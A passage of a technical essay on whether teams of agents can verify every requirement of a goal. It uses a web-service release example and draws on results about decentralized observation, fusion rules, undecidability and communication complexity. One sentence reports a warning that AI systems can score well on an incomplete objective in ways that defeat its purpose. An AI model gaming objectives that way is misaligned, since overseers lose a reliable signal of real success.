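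No agent ever knows that there is no outside copy of the user data. Applied to R4, the principle therefore implies that if the rule is to sign only when no such copy exists, the web-service team either never signs or breaks the rule in some possible state.

For other requirements, the principle is less demanding than qualification because the agent needs knowledge only in the states where it signs. The Deployer may sign for d ≥ t whenever version 3 is on the servers, although it isn't a qualified checker. Qualification becomes necessary if the agent must also sign every time the requirement holds, because it must then know that the requirement holds in every state where it does. Moses calls such a fact *local* to the agent. The agent also always knows when the requirement fails, because if a failing state looked to it like one where the requirement held, it wouldn't know that the requirement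 held in the latter state.

The stopping rule is therefore stricter than necessary to prevent false sign-offs. If d ≥ t were one of the team's requirements, the rule would ignore the Deployer's "met" even when version 3 is on the servers and so the Deployer can't be wrong.

### When some errors are acceptable

Few people who sign off a real project are certain that every requirement holds. Moses gives the example of a legal system that jails only the guilty, where a judge would have to know that the defendant did it. In *Probably Approximately Knowing*, Zamir and Moses (2020) point out that actual courts require guilt "beyond a reasonable doubt", and they study rules of the form "when the agent acts, the condition should hold with probability at least p".

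If a rule only requires a condition to hold in a given share of the cases in which an agent acts, the agent may act even when it is certain that the condition fails. In the paper's main example, Alice and Bob should fire together, and Bob must fire in at least 95% of the cases in which Alice does. Each message between them is lost with probability 0.1. Alice sends Bob two messages, and he replies "yes" if he receives at least one and "no" otherwise. Alice then fires whatever the reply, while Bob fires only if he received a message, which has probability 0.99. With probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009, Bob receives neither message and his "no" reaches Alice. She then fires knowing that he won't, but the protocol still meets the 95% standard because Bob fires in 99% of all cases.

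So an agent can violate the knowledge principle in individual sign-offs, but its average belief must stay close to what the principle requires. Zamir and Moses prove that the agent's *expected* degree of belief in the condition when it acts equals the probability that the condition holds when it acts. The theorem needs an independence assumption, which holds whenever the agent's local information determines whether it acts. Alice's belief is 1 after a "yes" (probability 0.891), 0 after a "no" (0.009) and 0.99 if she hears nothing (0.1). Her average belief is 0.891 + 0 + 0.099 = 0.99, which equals the probability that Bob fires when she does.

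An agent with a very reliable record must usually have strong grounds for acting. If the condition holds with probability 1 − ε² when the agent acts, then with probability at least 1 − ε the agent's belief that it holds is at least 1 − ε. For a success rate of 99%, the agent's belief must be at least 0.9 at least 90% of the times it acts. But its belief need not often reach the required success rate. Zamir and Moses construct cases in which the belief falls slightly short almost every time, yet the agent still meets the standard because on rare occasions it is certain.

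"Strong grounds" can come from a base rate instead of a check, and for R4 they would have to. Suppose that outside copies exist at 2% of releases, independently of anything the three agents see. A team that always signs is then right about R4 98% of the time, which satisfies a 95% standard without any checks. But its belief that R4 is met is 0.98 at every release, including the ones where the data has leaked, and closer study of the same views won't catch any of those. Estimating the 2% rate also requires that somebody was able to detect leaks at some stage.

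There may be no base rate. In Zamir and Moses's model, every uncertain event has a known probability once certain choices are fixed. They note that if an unspecified choice, rather than chance, determines whether Alice gets the order to fire, Bob may have no well-defined probability that she is firing. An insider deciding whether to copy the user database makes this kind of choice, and last year's leak rate doesn't determine what that person will do.

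## Whether a team's checks cover the whole goal

The web-service team can never confirm R3 (the deployed version is the tested version) or R4 (no outside copy of user data), and it could have found this out before the Coder wrote a line of the program. If Q_k is the set of agents qualified for requirement k, a team has coverage when

> Q_k ≠ ∅ for every requirement k

For the release, Q₁ contains only the Tester, Q₂ contains only the Deployer, and Q₃ and Q₄ are empty. Two of the four requirements have no checker, so the team doesn't have coverage.

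### Testing for coverage before work starts

Coverage doesn't depend on the actual state, because qualification doesn't. Amornbunchornvej calls this property "state-independent". Coverage can change only when a member joins or leaves, a member's view changes, or the requirements change. A team that has coverage keeps it when a member joins or a view widens, and a team without coverage can't gain it from an added requirement.

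Amornbunchornvej's planning procedure starts with a "coverage preflight", in which the planner works out each Q_k from the requirements and the agents' subspaces. If any Q_k is empty, part of the goal has no qualified checker, and the planner stops without searching for a plan. Otherwise it generates plans, asks the agents for their consent and has the qualified checkers inspect the result.

Giving up at this point makes sense only for a team that must confirm its result. The web-service team could still reach one of the nine states that satisfy its goal, so a team that can accept an unconfirmed R4 may reasonably go ahead.

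*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a similar precaution, "contract-first decomposition", for AI agents that delegate work to other agents or to people. *DelegateEval* (2026) describes this as splitting a task until automated tests, formal proofs or some other suitable method can establish that each piece is complete. *Intelligent AI Delegation* lists verifiability as a characteristic of a task, alongside cost and duration, and measures it by how difficult and expensive it is to validate the outcome. Coverage, by contrast, is yes-or-no and depends on the team as well as the task. For example, a team that includes the Deployer can easily verify R2 (encryption is on), but the Coder and the Tester alone cannot verify it at all.

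### Requirements that depend on the unseen part

Let S be the sum of the agents' subspaces, V₁ + … + Vₙ, which contains every sum of vectors from them. The unseen part is all the directions at right angles to S. In the web service, S contains the directions of s, t, r, d and e, and the unseen part is the line along c, the outside copy.

Amornbunchornvej's Theorem 1 is about requirements that can switch from met to unmet when the state moves along the unseen part. More exactly, suppose that some state x is in O_k and some nonzero z in the unseen part takes it to a state x + z outside O_k. Then requirement k has no qualified checker. The proof has four steps:

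1. Take any agent i. Its subspace V_i lies inside S and z is at right angles to S, so z is at right angles to V_i.
2. Therefore P_i z = 0, and P_i(x + z) = P_i x.
3. The states x and x + z look the same to agent i, but the requirement holds only in x, so agent i isn't qualified.
4. This argument works for every agent on the team, so Q_k is empty.

For R4, x can be state A from the background section and z can be (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1). Then x + z is state C, in which an outsider has copied the user database.

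The proof doesn't depend on where the team starts, which moves it has or who agrees to them, so no plan can help. The team can avoid the theorem's conclusion only by changing its members or their views.

In Amornbunchornvej's model, the unseen part limits what the team can do as well as what it can check. An agent thinks of a move only if, in its own view, the move brings the state closer to the goal. A move that lies wholly along the unseen part changes nobody's view, so nobody thinks of it. The unseen part can change only as a side effect of moves that somebody sees. If a deployment script leaves a copy of the user data on an outside server, none of the three agents will notice the copy or think of deleting it.

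### No single checker although nothing is unseen

The converse of the theorem is false, because a requirement can lack a qualified checker without depending on the unseen part. For example, the Tester sees the tested version and the Deployer sees the deployed one, so the team as a whole sees everything that matters to R3, but neither agent can check it.

In a smaller example, the state has two coordinates, each of two agents sees a different one, and the requirement is x₁ = x₂. The subspaces the agents see add up to the whole plane, so the unseen part contains only the zero vector. But agent 1 can't distinguish (1, 1) from (1, 2), and agent 2 can't distinguish (1, 1) from (2, 1). Of these three states, only (1, 1) meets the requirement, so neither agent can check it alone.

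For a requirement of the form ⟨a, x⟩ = b, the position of the weight vector a shows which situation the team is in.

| Position of a | Is there a qualified checker? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In some agent's subspace | Yes | R1, R2 |
| In S, but in no single agent's subspace | No | R3 |
| Not in S | No | R4 |

In describing the preflight, Amornbunchornvej cites Theorem 1 as the reason for every rejection. Rejecting R3 is correct, because the stopping rule requires a qualified checker for each requirement, but the theorem doesn't explain why R3 lacks one. The remedy depends on why the checker is missing. For R3, the team already has both version numbers and only has to bring them together, whereas for R4 it needs a new source of information, such as a member who monitors where the user data goes.

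### How the goal is written

Coverage depends on the list of requirements, not just on the set of states that satisfy all of them. In Amornbunchornvej's two-agent example, the goal is to reach the point (1, 0). Amornbunchornvej writes this goal as two requirements, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and the team has coverage because each agent can check one of them. If the goal were written as the single requirement "the state is (1, 0)", it would have no qualified checker, because agent 1 sees the same thing at (1, 0) and (1, 5) and agent 2 sees the same thing at (1, 0) and (7, 0). The stopping rule would then never be true, whereas with two requirements it is true exactly at (1, 0).

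A team can't get coverage of some requirements, such as x₁ = x₂, however finely it splits them. Agent 1 can check only conditions of the form "x₁ is in A", and agent 2 only conditions of the form "x₂ is in B". Any list of such conditions picks out a product set A × B, the set of all pairs with x₁ in A and x₂ in B. If a product set contains (1, 1) and (2, 2), then 1 is in A and 2 is in B, so it also contains (1, 2). The states with x₁ = x₂ include (1, 1) and (2, 2) but not (1, 2), so they don't form a product set, and no list of conditions that the two agents can check separately is equivalent to this requirement.

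The same reasoning gives a test for any team and any goal O. Some way of writing the goal has coverage exactly when

> O = P₁⁻¹(P₁ O) ∩ … ∩ Pₙ⁻¹(Pₙ O)

The right-hand side is the set of states that look to every agent like some goal state. If the equation holds, the team can use one requirement per agent, "the state looks to agent i like some goal state", which agent i can check. Conversely, if some list of requirements has coverage, then in any state that looks to every agent like some goal state, every qualified checker correctly answers "met", so the state satisfies the goal.

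The release goal contains nine states. Exactly 54 states, those with r = 1 and e = 1, look like a goal state to all three agents. The team would release in these same 54 states if it went ahead whenever nobody objected. Because there are more of these states than the nine in the goal, no rewording of the release goal gives this team coverage.

Control theorists have a matching notion for tasks defined as sequences of events. In *Cooperative Tasking for Deterministic Specification Automata* (2011), a task is decomposable if projecting it onto each agent's own events and running the projections in parallel gives back the original task. Some tasks aren't decomposable. An exact condition for decomposability was already known for two agents. For larger teams, the paper gives a procedure that splits off one agent at a time, but a task that fails it may still be decomposable.

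This is also a problem for contract-first decomposition. A delegator that keeps splitting R3 into pieces for the Tester and the Deployer to check separately will never finish, because no set of such pieces is equivalent to R3.

### Replacing a requirement with a standard

A team that can't check whether two values are equal can agree in advance on what both should be. If the release plan names version 2, the team can replace R3 with "the tested version is 2", which the Tester can check, and "the deployed version is 2", which the Deployer can check. When both hold, R3 holds. But both hold in only 24 of the 216 states, while R3 holds in 72, so the team now rejects 48 acceptable states in which the deployed version had been tested but wasn't version 2.

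Database designers have long used this technique to save messages between sites. *The Demarcation Protocol* (Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina, 1994) gives the example of two air bases that must keep at least 100 aircraft between them. If each base has 80 aircraft and agrees to keep at least 50, each can send away 30 without consulting the other. But the agreement also prevents one base from going down to 45 while the other has 80, even though the total would be 125.

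Either base may raise its own limit whenever it has enough aircraft to meet the higher one, but it may lower its limit only after the other base has raised its own by at least as much. If a message about a change is lost, one limit stays higher than necessary, which reduces flexibility somewhat but never endangers the total.

Equalities leave much less room for local changes. If two plants must pay exactly the same hourly wage, neither can change it alone. Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina note that maintaining strict equality takes a lot of work, because every change involves both sites, and that many applications can accept a small difference instead. If wages may differ by up to a dollar, both plants can agree to stay between $20 and $21, and each can then change its wage freely within that range. They would still have to reject a wage of $22 at both plants, even though equal wages meet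 the requirement.

How often a team must renegotiate its local standards depends on how well it chooses them. *The Homeostasis Protocol* (Roy, Kot and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that automates this choice for databases. The system replaces a global condition with local "treaties", which must together imply the global condition and all hold when they are agreed. Suppose the condition is x + y ≥ 20 and the current values are x = 10 and y = 13. The treaties x ≥ 9 and y ≥ 11 would work. Freezing both values at their current levels always works too, but it forces a new negotiation at every change. The system samples likely future workloads and looks for treaties that those workloads will rarely break.

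Mazumdar and Chrysanthis call this kind of rewriting "localization" and apply it to equalities and inequalities. In all of these systems, each site controls its own data and can refuse a change that would break its limit. Agents that only inspect can't block changes, so a standard helps them only if whoever does the work is trying to meet it. If the Deployer doesn't know that the release is version 2, the inspectors will mostly end up rejecting its work.

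No standard the three agents agree on can cover R4, because their checks cannot constrain c. If a standard accepts a state with no outside copy, it also accepts an otherwise identical state with one.

### Measuring partial coverage

The simplest measure of coverage is the share of requirements that have a qualified checker, which is 50% for the release. Rewriting the requirements can change this figure without changing the goal. Combining R1 and R2 into "the tests passed and encryption is on" leaves three requirements, none of which has a qualified checker, so coverage drops to 0%. Adding six requirements that hold in every state, such as "the deployed version is 1, 2 or 3", to the original four raises coverage from 50% to 80%, because everyone is qualified to check the new ones.

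Weighting the requirements helps against padding, since a requirement that can't fail should get a weight of zero. If R1 and R2 each have weight 1, R3 has weight 3 and R4 has weight 5, the team covers 20% of the total weight by checking only R1 and R2. However, weights don't help against merging, and somebody has to choose them.

A team with checkers for three of its four requirements can catch more failures than a team with none, but neither team can validate its goal in any state. The table shows what would happen if a team released whenever no qualified checker objected.

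| Requirements with a checker | States in which the team releases | Goal states among them |
|---|---|---|
| R1, R2 | 54 | 9 |
| R1, R2, R4 | 27 | 9 |
| R1, R2, R3 | 18 | 9 |
| All four | 9 | 9 |

A checker for R3 and a checker for R4 would each raise the share of covered requirements to 75%. The R3 checker rules out more states, but the R4 checker may still be the better choice, because some states occur far more often than others. If the automated pipeline almost never deploys the wrong version and user data often leaks, the team should find a checker for R4 before one for R3. Good weights therefore reflect both how likely each requirement is to fail unnoticed and how much harm the failure would do.

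The release's four requirements have 1, 1, 0 and 0 qualified checkers, so the team loses its check on R1 when the Tester goes on holiday. If every requirement has at least m checkers, the team keeps coverage after losing any m − 1 members. Extra checkers also help catch mistakes, but they help less if they tend to make the same mistakes as each other, as copies of one AI model might.

Amornbunchornvej's simulations use another measure, span coverage, which is how much of the task space lies in at least one member's view. Randomly generated teams with greater span coverage had higher rates of attainment and validated completion. Theorem 1 predicts this, since fewer requirements depend on the unseen part of the space when that part is smaller. But full span coverage doesn't guarantee that every requirement has a checker, as x₁ = x₂ shows. A team with low span coverage can also check its whole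 goal if the goal involves only what its members see.

Amornbunchornvej describes the simulations as illustrations of the theorems, "not empirical validation". The program also tries only one length for each move, the one that looks best to the agent proposing it, so it can miss a plan that exists. Amornbunchornvej suggests testing on real teams whether projects better staffed with checkers are more likely to reach a valid completion.

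### Choosing the smallest team that covers the goal

Suppose a manager knows which requirements each candidate could check. Finding the fewest candidates who can together check every requirement is the *set cover* problem, a standard problem in computer science. Each candidate corresponds to the set of requirements they could check, and the chosen sets must together cover every requirement.

For the release, the pool might include an Auditor who sees t, r, d and e and a Monitor who sees c. The Auditor can check R1, R2 and R3, and the Monitor can check R4. Together they cover the whole goal, while the original team of three covers half of it.

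Set cover is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Choosing a team is just as hard, because any set cover problem can be turned into a team-choice problem. The state has one coordinate for each item to be covered, and each requirement is that one of these coordinates is 0. Each candidate sees the coordinates of the items in its set, so it is qualified for exactly those requirements. With a pool of 20 candidates, a computer can try all of the roughly one million possible teams, so the hardness matters only for much larger pools.

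A common shortcut is the *greedy* method, in which the manager keeps adding the candidate who covers the most requirements that still lack a checker. It doesn't always find the smallest team. Suppose a company has a website and a phone app, and each must be fast, secure and accessible to blind users. A website specialist can check all three requirements for the website, an app specialist can check all three for the app, and an engineer can check speed and security for both. A manager using the greedy method picks the engineer first, who covers four requirements, and then has to add both specialists to check accessibility, even though the two specialists could have checked all six requirements without the engineer.

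For m requirements, the greedy team is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m times as large as the smallest one. This factor is about 5.2 for 100 requirements and grows like the natural logarithm of m. *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition* (2013) proves that guaranteeing a factor of (1 − ε) ln m is NP-hard for every ε > 0, so no fast method can do much better in the worst case unless P = NP. If the manager can use only a fixed number of checkers, the greedy method covers at least 63% as many requirements as the best team of that size.

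The smallest covering team may not be the best one. A single agent who sees everything could cover the whole goal, but it would also be a single point of failure with access to all the company's secrets. Tomašev and colleagues warn that tasks which need a lot of outside information expose more private data. A manager can account for these risks by giving each candidate a weight and looking for the team with the lowest total weight. A version of the greedy method that compares weight per newly covered requirement has the same guarantee.

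A team whose checks cover the whole goal may still be unable to do the work. Amornbunchornvej leaves a larger problem for future research, which is to find the smallest team that can plan the work, will agree to do it and can confirm the result.

### When the list of requirements is incomplete

The release team could get full coverage by deleting R3 and R4 from its list. The stopping rule would then be true in 54 states, including some in which the public is running an untested program and strangers have the user data. High coverage therefore means little if the list is incomplete, and a manager who rewards it gives the team a reason to drop requirements that nobody can check. Tomašev and colleagues describe the same danger in AI systems, which can score well on an incomplete objective in ways that defeat its purpose.

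Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina faced a milder form of this objection, because their method works only if somebody lists the constraints explicitly. They replied that programmers have to understand the constraints anyway to write correct programs. They added that only constraints spanning several sites need listing, and that these tend to be simple. This reply is fair for stock levels and wage rates, but less convincing for a goal such as "the release is safe", where the list may omit a requirement that nobody has thought of.

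Roy and colleagues avoid the manual list by deriving the conditions from the programs, all of which their system needs in advance. This removes some human error, but it finds only conditions that affect what the programs do. If nothing in the web service's code depends on whether an outsider has a copy of the database, this kind of analysis would not find R4.

The preflight can't find a missing requirement either, but it forces the team to write down its list, so other people can read it and object. It also lets the team keep R3 and R4 on the list and honestly report them as "unknown". Omissions from the description of the state are harder to spot. If the modeller had left out c, nobody could have written R4 down, and the unseen part would have appeared empty.

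## Requirements that no single agent can check

The web-service team needs only one message to decide R3 (the deployed version is the tested version). If the Deployer tells the Tester which version is on the servers, and the message arrives and is true, the Tester can compare that version with the one it tested.

How much the agents in a team have to share depends on the requirement. For some requirements, one agent always knows whether the requirement is met and only has to announce it. For others, the agents have to share complete records of what they have seen.

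### Someone always knows, but not always the same agent

Suppose the web service now runs in two data centres, East and West, each with its own copy of the database. Each copy either accepts changes or is read-only, and a switch sends all public traffic to one of the centres. Each centre has one agent, which can see the switch and its own centre's copy of the database but not the other copy.

The requirement is that whichever centre receives the traffic has a database that accepts changes. Neither agent is a qualified checker, because the East agent can't judge the requirement when traffic goes to West, and the West agent can't judge it when traffic goes to East. But in each of the eight possible states, one of them knows whether the requirement is met.

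Tripakis and Rudie call this condition "at least one can tell". Each agent answers "met", "not met" or "unknown". Definite answers are always correct, so they can't contradict each other, and the team can accept any of them without a coordinator to weigh the answers. Amornbunchornvej's stopping rule would never accept this requirement, because it counts only the answers of agents that are qualified in every state. A rule that accepted any definite "met" would stop in exactly the right states.

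The example depends on both agents seeing the switch. If every combination of views can occur and the team has no qualified checker, there is some state in which no agent can tell whether the requirement is met. Without a qualified checker, each agent has at least one view that fits both a state that meets the requirement and a state that breaks it, and all the agents can have such views at once. With the two data centres, this combination is impossible because the East agent is unsure only when the switch points to West, and the West agent is unsure only when it points to East.

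The original three agents see separate items, so every combination of their views can occur and the condition doesn't help them with R3. The condition also doesn't help with a single linear equation in Amornbunchornvej's task space, even if views overlap, because an agent that isn't qualified for such an equation can never tell whether it holds.

Tripakis and Rudie also express the condition as a pair of equations. Let O be the set of possible states that meet the requirement and N the set of possible states that break it. If we count only possible states on the right-hand sides too, at least one agent can always tell exactly when

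> O = P₁⁻¹(P₁ O) ∩ … ∩ Pₙ⁻¹(Pₙ O)
>
> N = P₁⁻¹(P₁ N) ∩ … ∩ Pₙ⁻¹(Pₙ N)

The first equation says that O is decomposable, which is the earlier test for whether some way of writing a goal has coverage. It holds exactly when, in every bad state, some agent knows it is bad. The second equation holds exactly when, in every good state, some agent knows it is good.

A program can check both equations even for systems with infinitely many possible histories. If finite automata with p and m states recognise the possible histories and the good ones, the check for n agents takes time at most proportional to pⁿ⁺²mⁿ⁺¹. The program searches for a history that no agent can judge and, for each agent, a history of the opposite kind that looks the same to that agent, so it has to follow n + 1 histories at once. Each additional agent multiplies the bound by pm. If both automata have ten states, the bound is 10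 million for two agents and 10 trillion for five.

### One yes or no from each agent

A team of agents can sometimes get the right answer even when no single agent knows it. *A Uniform Approach to Compare Architectures in Decentralized Discrete-Event Systems* (2022) states the general problem as finding a decision function for each agent and a *fusion rule* that always combines the agents' decisions into the correct answer.

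The two classic fusion rules come from supervisory control, where supervisors decide whether to allow an event. The AND rule allows the event only if every supervisor approves, while the OR rule allows it if at least one does. Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2016), in *Relative Coobservability in Decentralized Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, credit the condition under which the AND rule works to Rudie and Wonham in 1992, and the one for the OR rule to Yoo and Lafortune in 2002. Yin (2026), in *Decentralized Decision-Making for Finite-State Systems over Finite Alphabets is Undecidable*, traces the OR rule itself to a 1997 paper by Prosser, Kam and Kwatny.

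Suppose the requirement is that both databases accept changes. If each agent says yes when its own database accepts changes and no otherwise, the AND rule always gives the right answer. But when the requirement holds, neither agent knows that it does, because neither sees the other's database. If the requirement is only that at least one database accepts changes, the OR rule gives the right answer from the same reports, but neither agent can tell on its own that the requirement has failed.

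Under the AND rule, an agent has to say yes to every view that some good state produces, because a single no would block approval. It can say no to every other view, because the state is then certainly bad. This gives each agent one candidate decision function that doesn't depend on what the others do, so the team only has to test whether these functions together ever approve a bad state. They never approve one if and only if the first of the two equations holds. The same argument, with yes and no swapped, applies to the OR rule and the second equation. So both rules work if and only if, in every state, at least one agent can tell whether the state is good or bad.

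The table compares four requirements for the two data centres. XOR (exclusive-or) is a rule that returns yes when the two agents' reports differ.

| Requirement | At least one can tell | AND works | OR works | XOR works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The database receiving traffic accepts changes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both accept changes | No | Yes | No | No |
| At least one accepts changes | No | No | Yes | No |
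| Exactly one accepts changes | No | No | No | Yes |

Testing for the AND rule alone takes time at most proportional to pmⁿ⁺¹. With ten-state automata and two agents, this bound is 10,000 instead of 10 million, but it still grows quickly with the number of agents. *Deciding Co-observability is PSPACE-Complete* (2003) shows that the corresponding test for supervisors is PSPACE-complete, so there is probably no efficient method for large teams.

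If a rule doesn't work, the agents can communicate just enough to make it work. *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication* (2015) takes this approach for supervisors that use the AND rule. The Deployer's message to the Tester does the same for R3. Once the Tester knows both version numbers, it can object whenever they differ.

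### Exclusive-or and Yin's theorem

The last requirement in the table, that exactly one of the two databases accepts changes, is realistic. If both accept changes, the copies may come to differ, and if neither does, users can't save anything. If we write 1 for a database that accepts changes and 0 for one that doesn't, the requirement is that the two bits have an odd sum. Neither agent can tell from its own bit whether this holds, because the other bit could make the sum odd or even. But if each agent reports its bit, the XOR rule always gives the right answer.

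The agents now report on their own databases instead of judging the requirement. A 1 from the East agent means only that its database accepts changes. Yin notes that researchers have rarely considered XOR as a fusion rule because it has no natural meaning in control. XOR would forbid an event even when both supervisors voted to allow it.

One bit from each agent isn't always enough. With two versions of the program, the Tester and the Deployer could use XOR to decide R3, with one of them reversing its report, but no fusion rule works with three versions. The Tester has only two possible reports, so it must give the same report for two of the versions, say 1 and 2. If version 2 is on the servers, the pair of reports is then the same whether version 1 or version 2 was tested, but R3 holds only if version 2 was tested.

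A team can easily check whether XOR works for a finite list of states. It first assigns the report 0 to one of agent 1's views. Each state that produces this view then fixes one of agent 2's reports, which must be 1 if the requirement holds in that state and 0 if it doesn't. Those reports fix more of agent 1's reports, and so on. If any view would need both 0 and 1, no suitable decision functions exist. If the chain ends without a conflict, the team starts again from any view that still has no report.

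Yin's theorem is about systems whose histories can be arbitrarily long, where such a chain may never end. Yin proves that when two agents each give one bit and the XOR rule combines them, the problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no program can correctly determine, for every finite-state system and requirement, whether suitable decision functions exist.

The proof uses the Thue word problem, a classic undecidable problem. Given a list of rules for replacing one piece of text with another, in either direction, the problem is to determine whether a word α can become another word β. For example, if ab and ba are interchangeable and so are c and bb, then abc can become bac and then babb.

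Yin builds a system in which each agent reads a word, and hidden events determine which words they get. There are three kinds of history:

- Both agents read the same word w. The correct answer is 0, so under XOR they have to give the same report. Each word therefore has a single report, C(w), that both agents use.
- The agents read two words that differ by one replacement. The correct answer is again 0, so these words must have the same report. It follows that C is the same for all words that can become one another.
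- Agent 1 reads α and agent 2 reads β. The correct answer is 1, so C(α) and C(β) must differ.

If α can become β, these demands contradict each other. If it can't, the agents can report 0 for every word that α can become and 1 for all other words. So a program that could always determine whether suitable decision functions exist could solve the Thue word problem, which no program can do.

The construction doesn't work for AND or OR. Under AND, an answer of 0 to a shared word only means the agents don't both report 1, so their reports may still differ. Under OR, it means both report 0 for every word, so they can never produce the 1 that α and β require. Yin attributes the difference to AND and OR being *monotone*, meaning that changing a report from 0 to 1 never changes the answer from 1 to 0. This is why each agent has a best decision function under these rules, whatever the others do. Under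 XOR, the right report depends on what the other agent reports.

Earlier undecidability results left open whether the difficulty came from unrestricted communication. *Equivalence of Decentralized Observation, Diagnosis, and Control Problems in Discrete-event Systems* (2022) derives such a result for control problems, but only when the fusion rule is unrestricted. Yin's result holds for one-bit reports and a fixed rule, and it extends to supervisory control and to detecting or predicting faults. It is still unknown exactly which fusion rules make the problem decidable. Limiting the agents' memory can also make it decidable, because a program can then in principle try every possible pair of decision functions.

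### Pooling everything the agents have seen

Agents can send more than one bit without sending everything. In one scheme that Yin describes, each agent sends the set of states it considers possible, and the coordinator takes the states that appear in every set. In the original web service, the Tester and the Deployer would each send a set of 36 states. The two sets share six states. The tested version is the same in all six, and so is the deployed version, so the coordinator can decide R3.

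*Reasoning About Knowledge*, the textbook by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, calls what a group can work out this way *distributed knowledge*. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if the fact is true in every state that all the members consider possible. No individual member has to know it. The Tester and the Deployer have distributed knowledge of whether R3 holds, even if they never speak to each other.

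The most a team can do is to pool all its observations. Tripakis (2004), in *Distributed Observation Problems*, studies a system in which each observer records what it sees and sends the record to a central decision point after the run. The requirement is *jointly observable* if the decision point can always give the right answer. This is the case exactly when there is no pair of possible histories x and y such that

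> P_i x = P_i y for every agent i, but the requirement holds only in x

A requirement is jointly observable if an imaginary agent with everyone's view would be a qualified checker for it. Equivalently, the group always has distributed knowledge of whether the requirement holds. Pooling the agents' views makes R3 decidable but not R4 (no outside copy of user data), because R4 depends on the part of the system that no agent sees.

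Pooling can also fail when each event is seen by at least one agent. Suppose the tests must run before the deployment. The Tester's record shows a test run and the Deployer's shows a deployment, but if neither record has times, nobody can work out which came first. Tripakis gives this example in abstract form, with two possible histories, ab and ba, and two observers that each see one letter. Synchronised clocks would solve the problem, but Tripakis notes that giving them to local monitors is often impractical.

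A requirement is jointly observable if at least one agent can always tell whether a history is good or bad, but some jointly observable requirements don't meet this condition. Tripakis and Rudie learned this from a student, Martijn Goorden, who noticed that an example in one of Tripakis's lectures was jointly observable although no single observer seemed able to tell. In the paper's example, agent 1 sees only the event a and agent 2 sees only b. Good histories repeat ab any number of times, written (ab)\*, and bad histories have one or more extra b's at the end. If a is a request and b is a reply, a faulty system sends too many replies.

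If the agents pool their records, they only have to compare the number of a's with the number of b's. Neither agent can recognise the bad history abb on its own, because agent 1 sees one a, as it would after the good history ab, and agent 2 sees two b's, as it would after the good history abab.

This example also shows that a fixed, finite set of reports cannot always replace the full records. If agent 1 has only a thousand possible reports, it must give the same report for two different numbers of requests, say 5 and 2,000. If agent 2 has seen 2,000 replies, the fusion rule receives the same reports in both cases, but only the case with 2,000 requests is good. Agent 1 could send its count instead, but the count has no upper limit, so the message can be arbitrarily long.

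### What a team can't test in advance

Tripakis showed that joint observability is undecidable for two or more observers. Giua, Mahulea and Seatzu (2018) attribute this to the length of the observed sequences, which can grow without limit. Joint observability is a weaker condition than requiring at least one agent to be able to tell on its own whether the requirement was met, since it lets the agents pool their records. Yet only the stricter condition has a general test.

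Given one finite record from each agent, a program can correctly answer "met", "not met" or "unknown", as Tripakis and Rudie's checker does for a single observer. However, it is undecidable whether the decision point will always be able to answer, meaning that no program can determine in advance for every system whether "unknown" will ever come up.

A team can sometimes find out in advance that pooling records won't be enough. A program can search through longer and longer pairs of histories for a good one and a bad one that produce the same records. If such a pair exists, the program will eventually find it and prove that pooling isn't enough. If none exists, the search may go on forever, and the team will never learn from the search alone that pooling is enough.

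The test is possible under some restrictions. Tripakis considers systems in which two neighbouring events can always swap places if no observer sees both of them. If every event has an observer, two histories then produce the same records exactly when such swaps turn one into the other. A program therefore only has to check whether a swap can turn a good history into a bad one. If some events have no observer, it also has to check whether a single observer who saw everything the team sees could tell good histories from bad ones. The systems Tripakis considers include those for which the designer has no model and has to treat every sequence of events as possible.

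The agents can also pool their records at intervals instead of only at the end. Cabasino, Giua and colleagues prove that two related properties are decidable in a setting where the sites synchronise. They give an algorithm that computes when the sites must synchronise to detect every illegal history immediately.

None of this affects the original web service, because anyone can sort its 216 states by the three agents' combined views.

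### What pooling costs

Pooling can require far more communication than stating the yes-or-no answer. Suppose the Tester and the Deployer don't trust the version labels and want to know whether their copies of the program are identical. One agent could send its whole copy to the other, but if the copy is one gigabyte, that takes 8 billion bits. Computer scientists call this comparison the *equality problem*. It belongs to communication complexity, the study of how many bits two parties must exchange to get an answer that depends on both their inputs.

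Without randomness, no method can guarantee the right answer with fewer than 8 billion bits in the worst case. The reason is again that two situations can look the same to an agent. Suppose the agents would exchange the same messages whether both had file x or both had a different file y. They would also exchange those messages if the Tester had x and the Deployer had y, because each agent sees only its own file and the messages so far. They would then wrongly conclude that the files are equal. Each of the 2ⁿ possible n-bit files therefore needs a different exchange of messages, which requires at least n bits for some of the files.

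If the agents can accept a small probability of error, about 90 bits are enough. The Tester treats its file as one number and divides it by a prime chosen at random from the first 800 billion primes. It sends the prime and the remainder, which take at most 45 bits each. The Deployer then checks whether its own file gives the same remainder. Equal files always pass, and different files pass only if the prime divides the difference between the two numbers. That difference has fewer than 8 billion distinct prime factors, so the probability of error is below 1%. With ten independently chosen primes, the agents need about 900 bits and the probability of error falls below 1 in 10²⁰.

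This saving depends on the requirement, because the fingerprint shows whether two files are equal but not where they differ or whether they are acceptably close. The Tester also has to choose the prime at random. If it always used the same one, somebody could prepare a different file that gave the same remainder.

### Monitors that bargain over information

Sharing everything can also overload networks, undermine a modular design and expose sensitive data, as Catta, Ferrando and Malvone pointed out in *Runtime Verification with Rational Multi-Monitors* (2025). They propose monitors that decide during operation what to request and what to offer in return.

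The main example is a smart home with three monitors. The first observes the coffee machine, gas valve and oven in the kitchen. The second detects whether the tenants are asleep, in the bathroom or at home, and the third observes the laundry area. The first monitor has to check that the gas valve is never open while the tenants sleep, but it can't detect whether they are asleep. The second has to check that the machine makes coffee when the tenants get up and go to the bathroom, so it needs information from the kitchen. These two monitors can give each other the information they lack.

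The monitors work in rounds. Each lists the items it needs and requests as many as its budget allows. An orchestrator then uses a model checker to check whether a set of trades can satisfy these requests. Every trade exchanges one item for another, and a monitor uses its budget only when a trade takes place. The monitors share the agreed items for a fixed number of events, run their checks and start another round if they have no final verdict.

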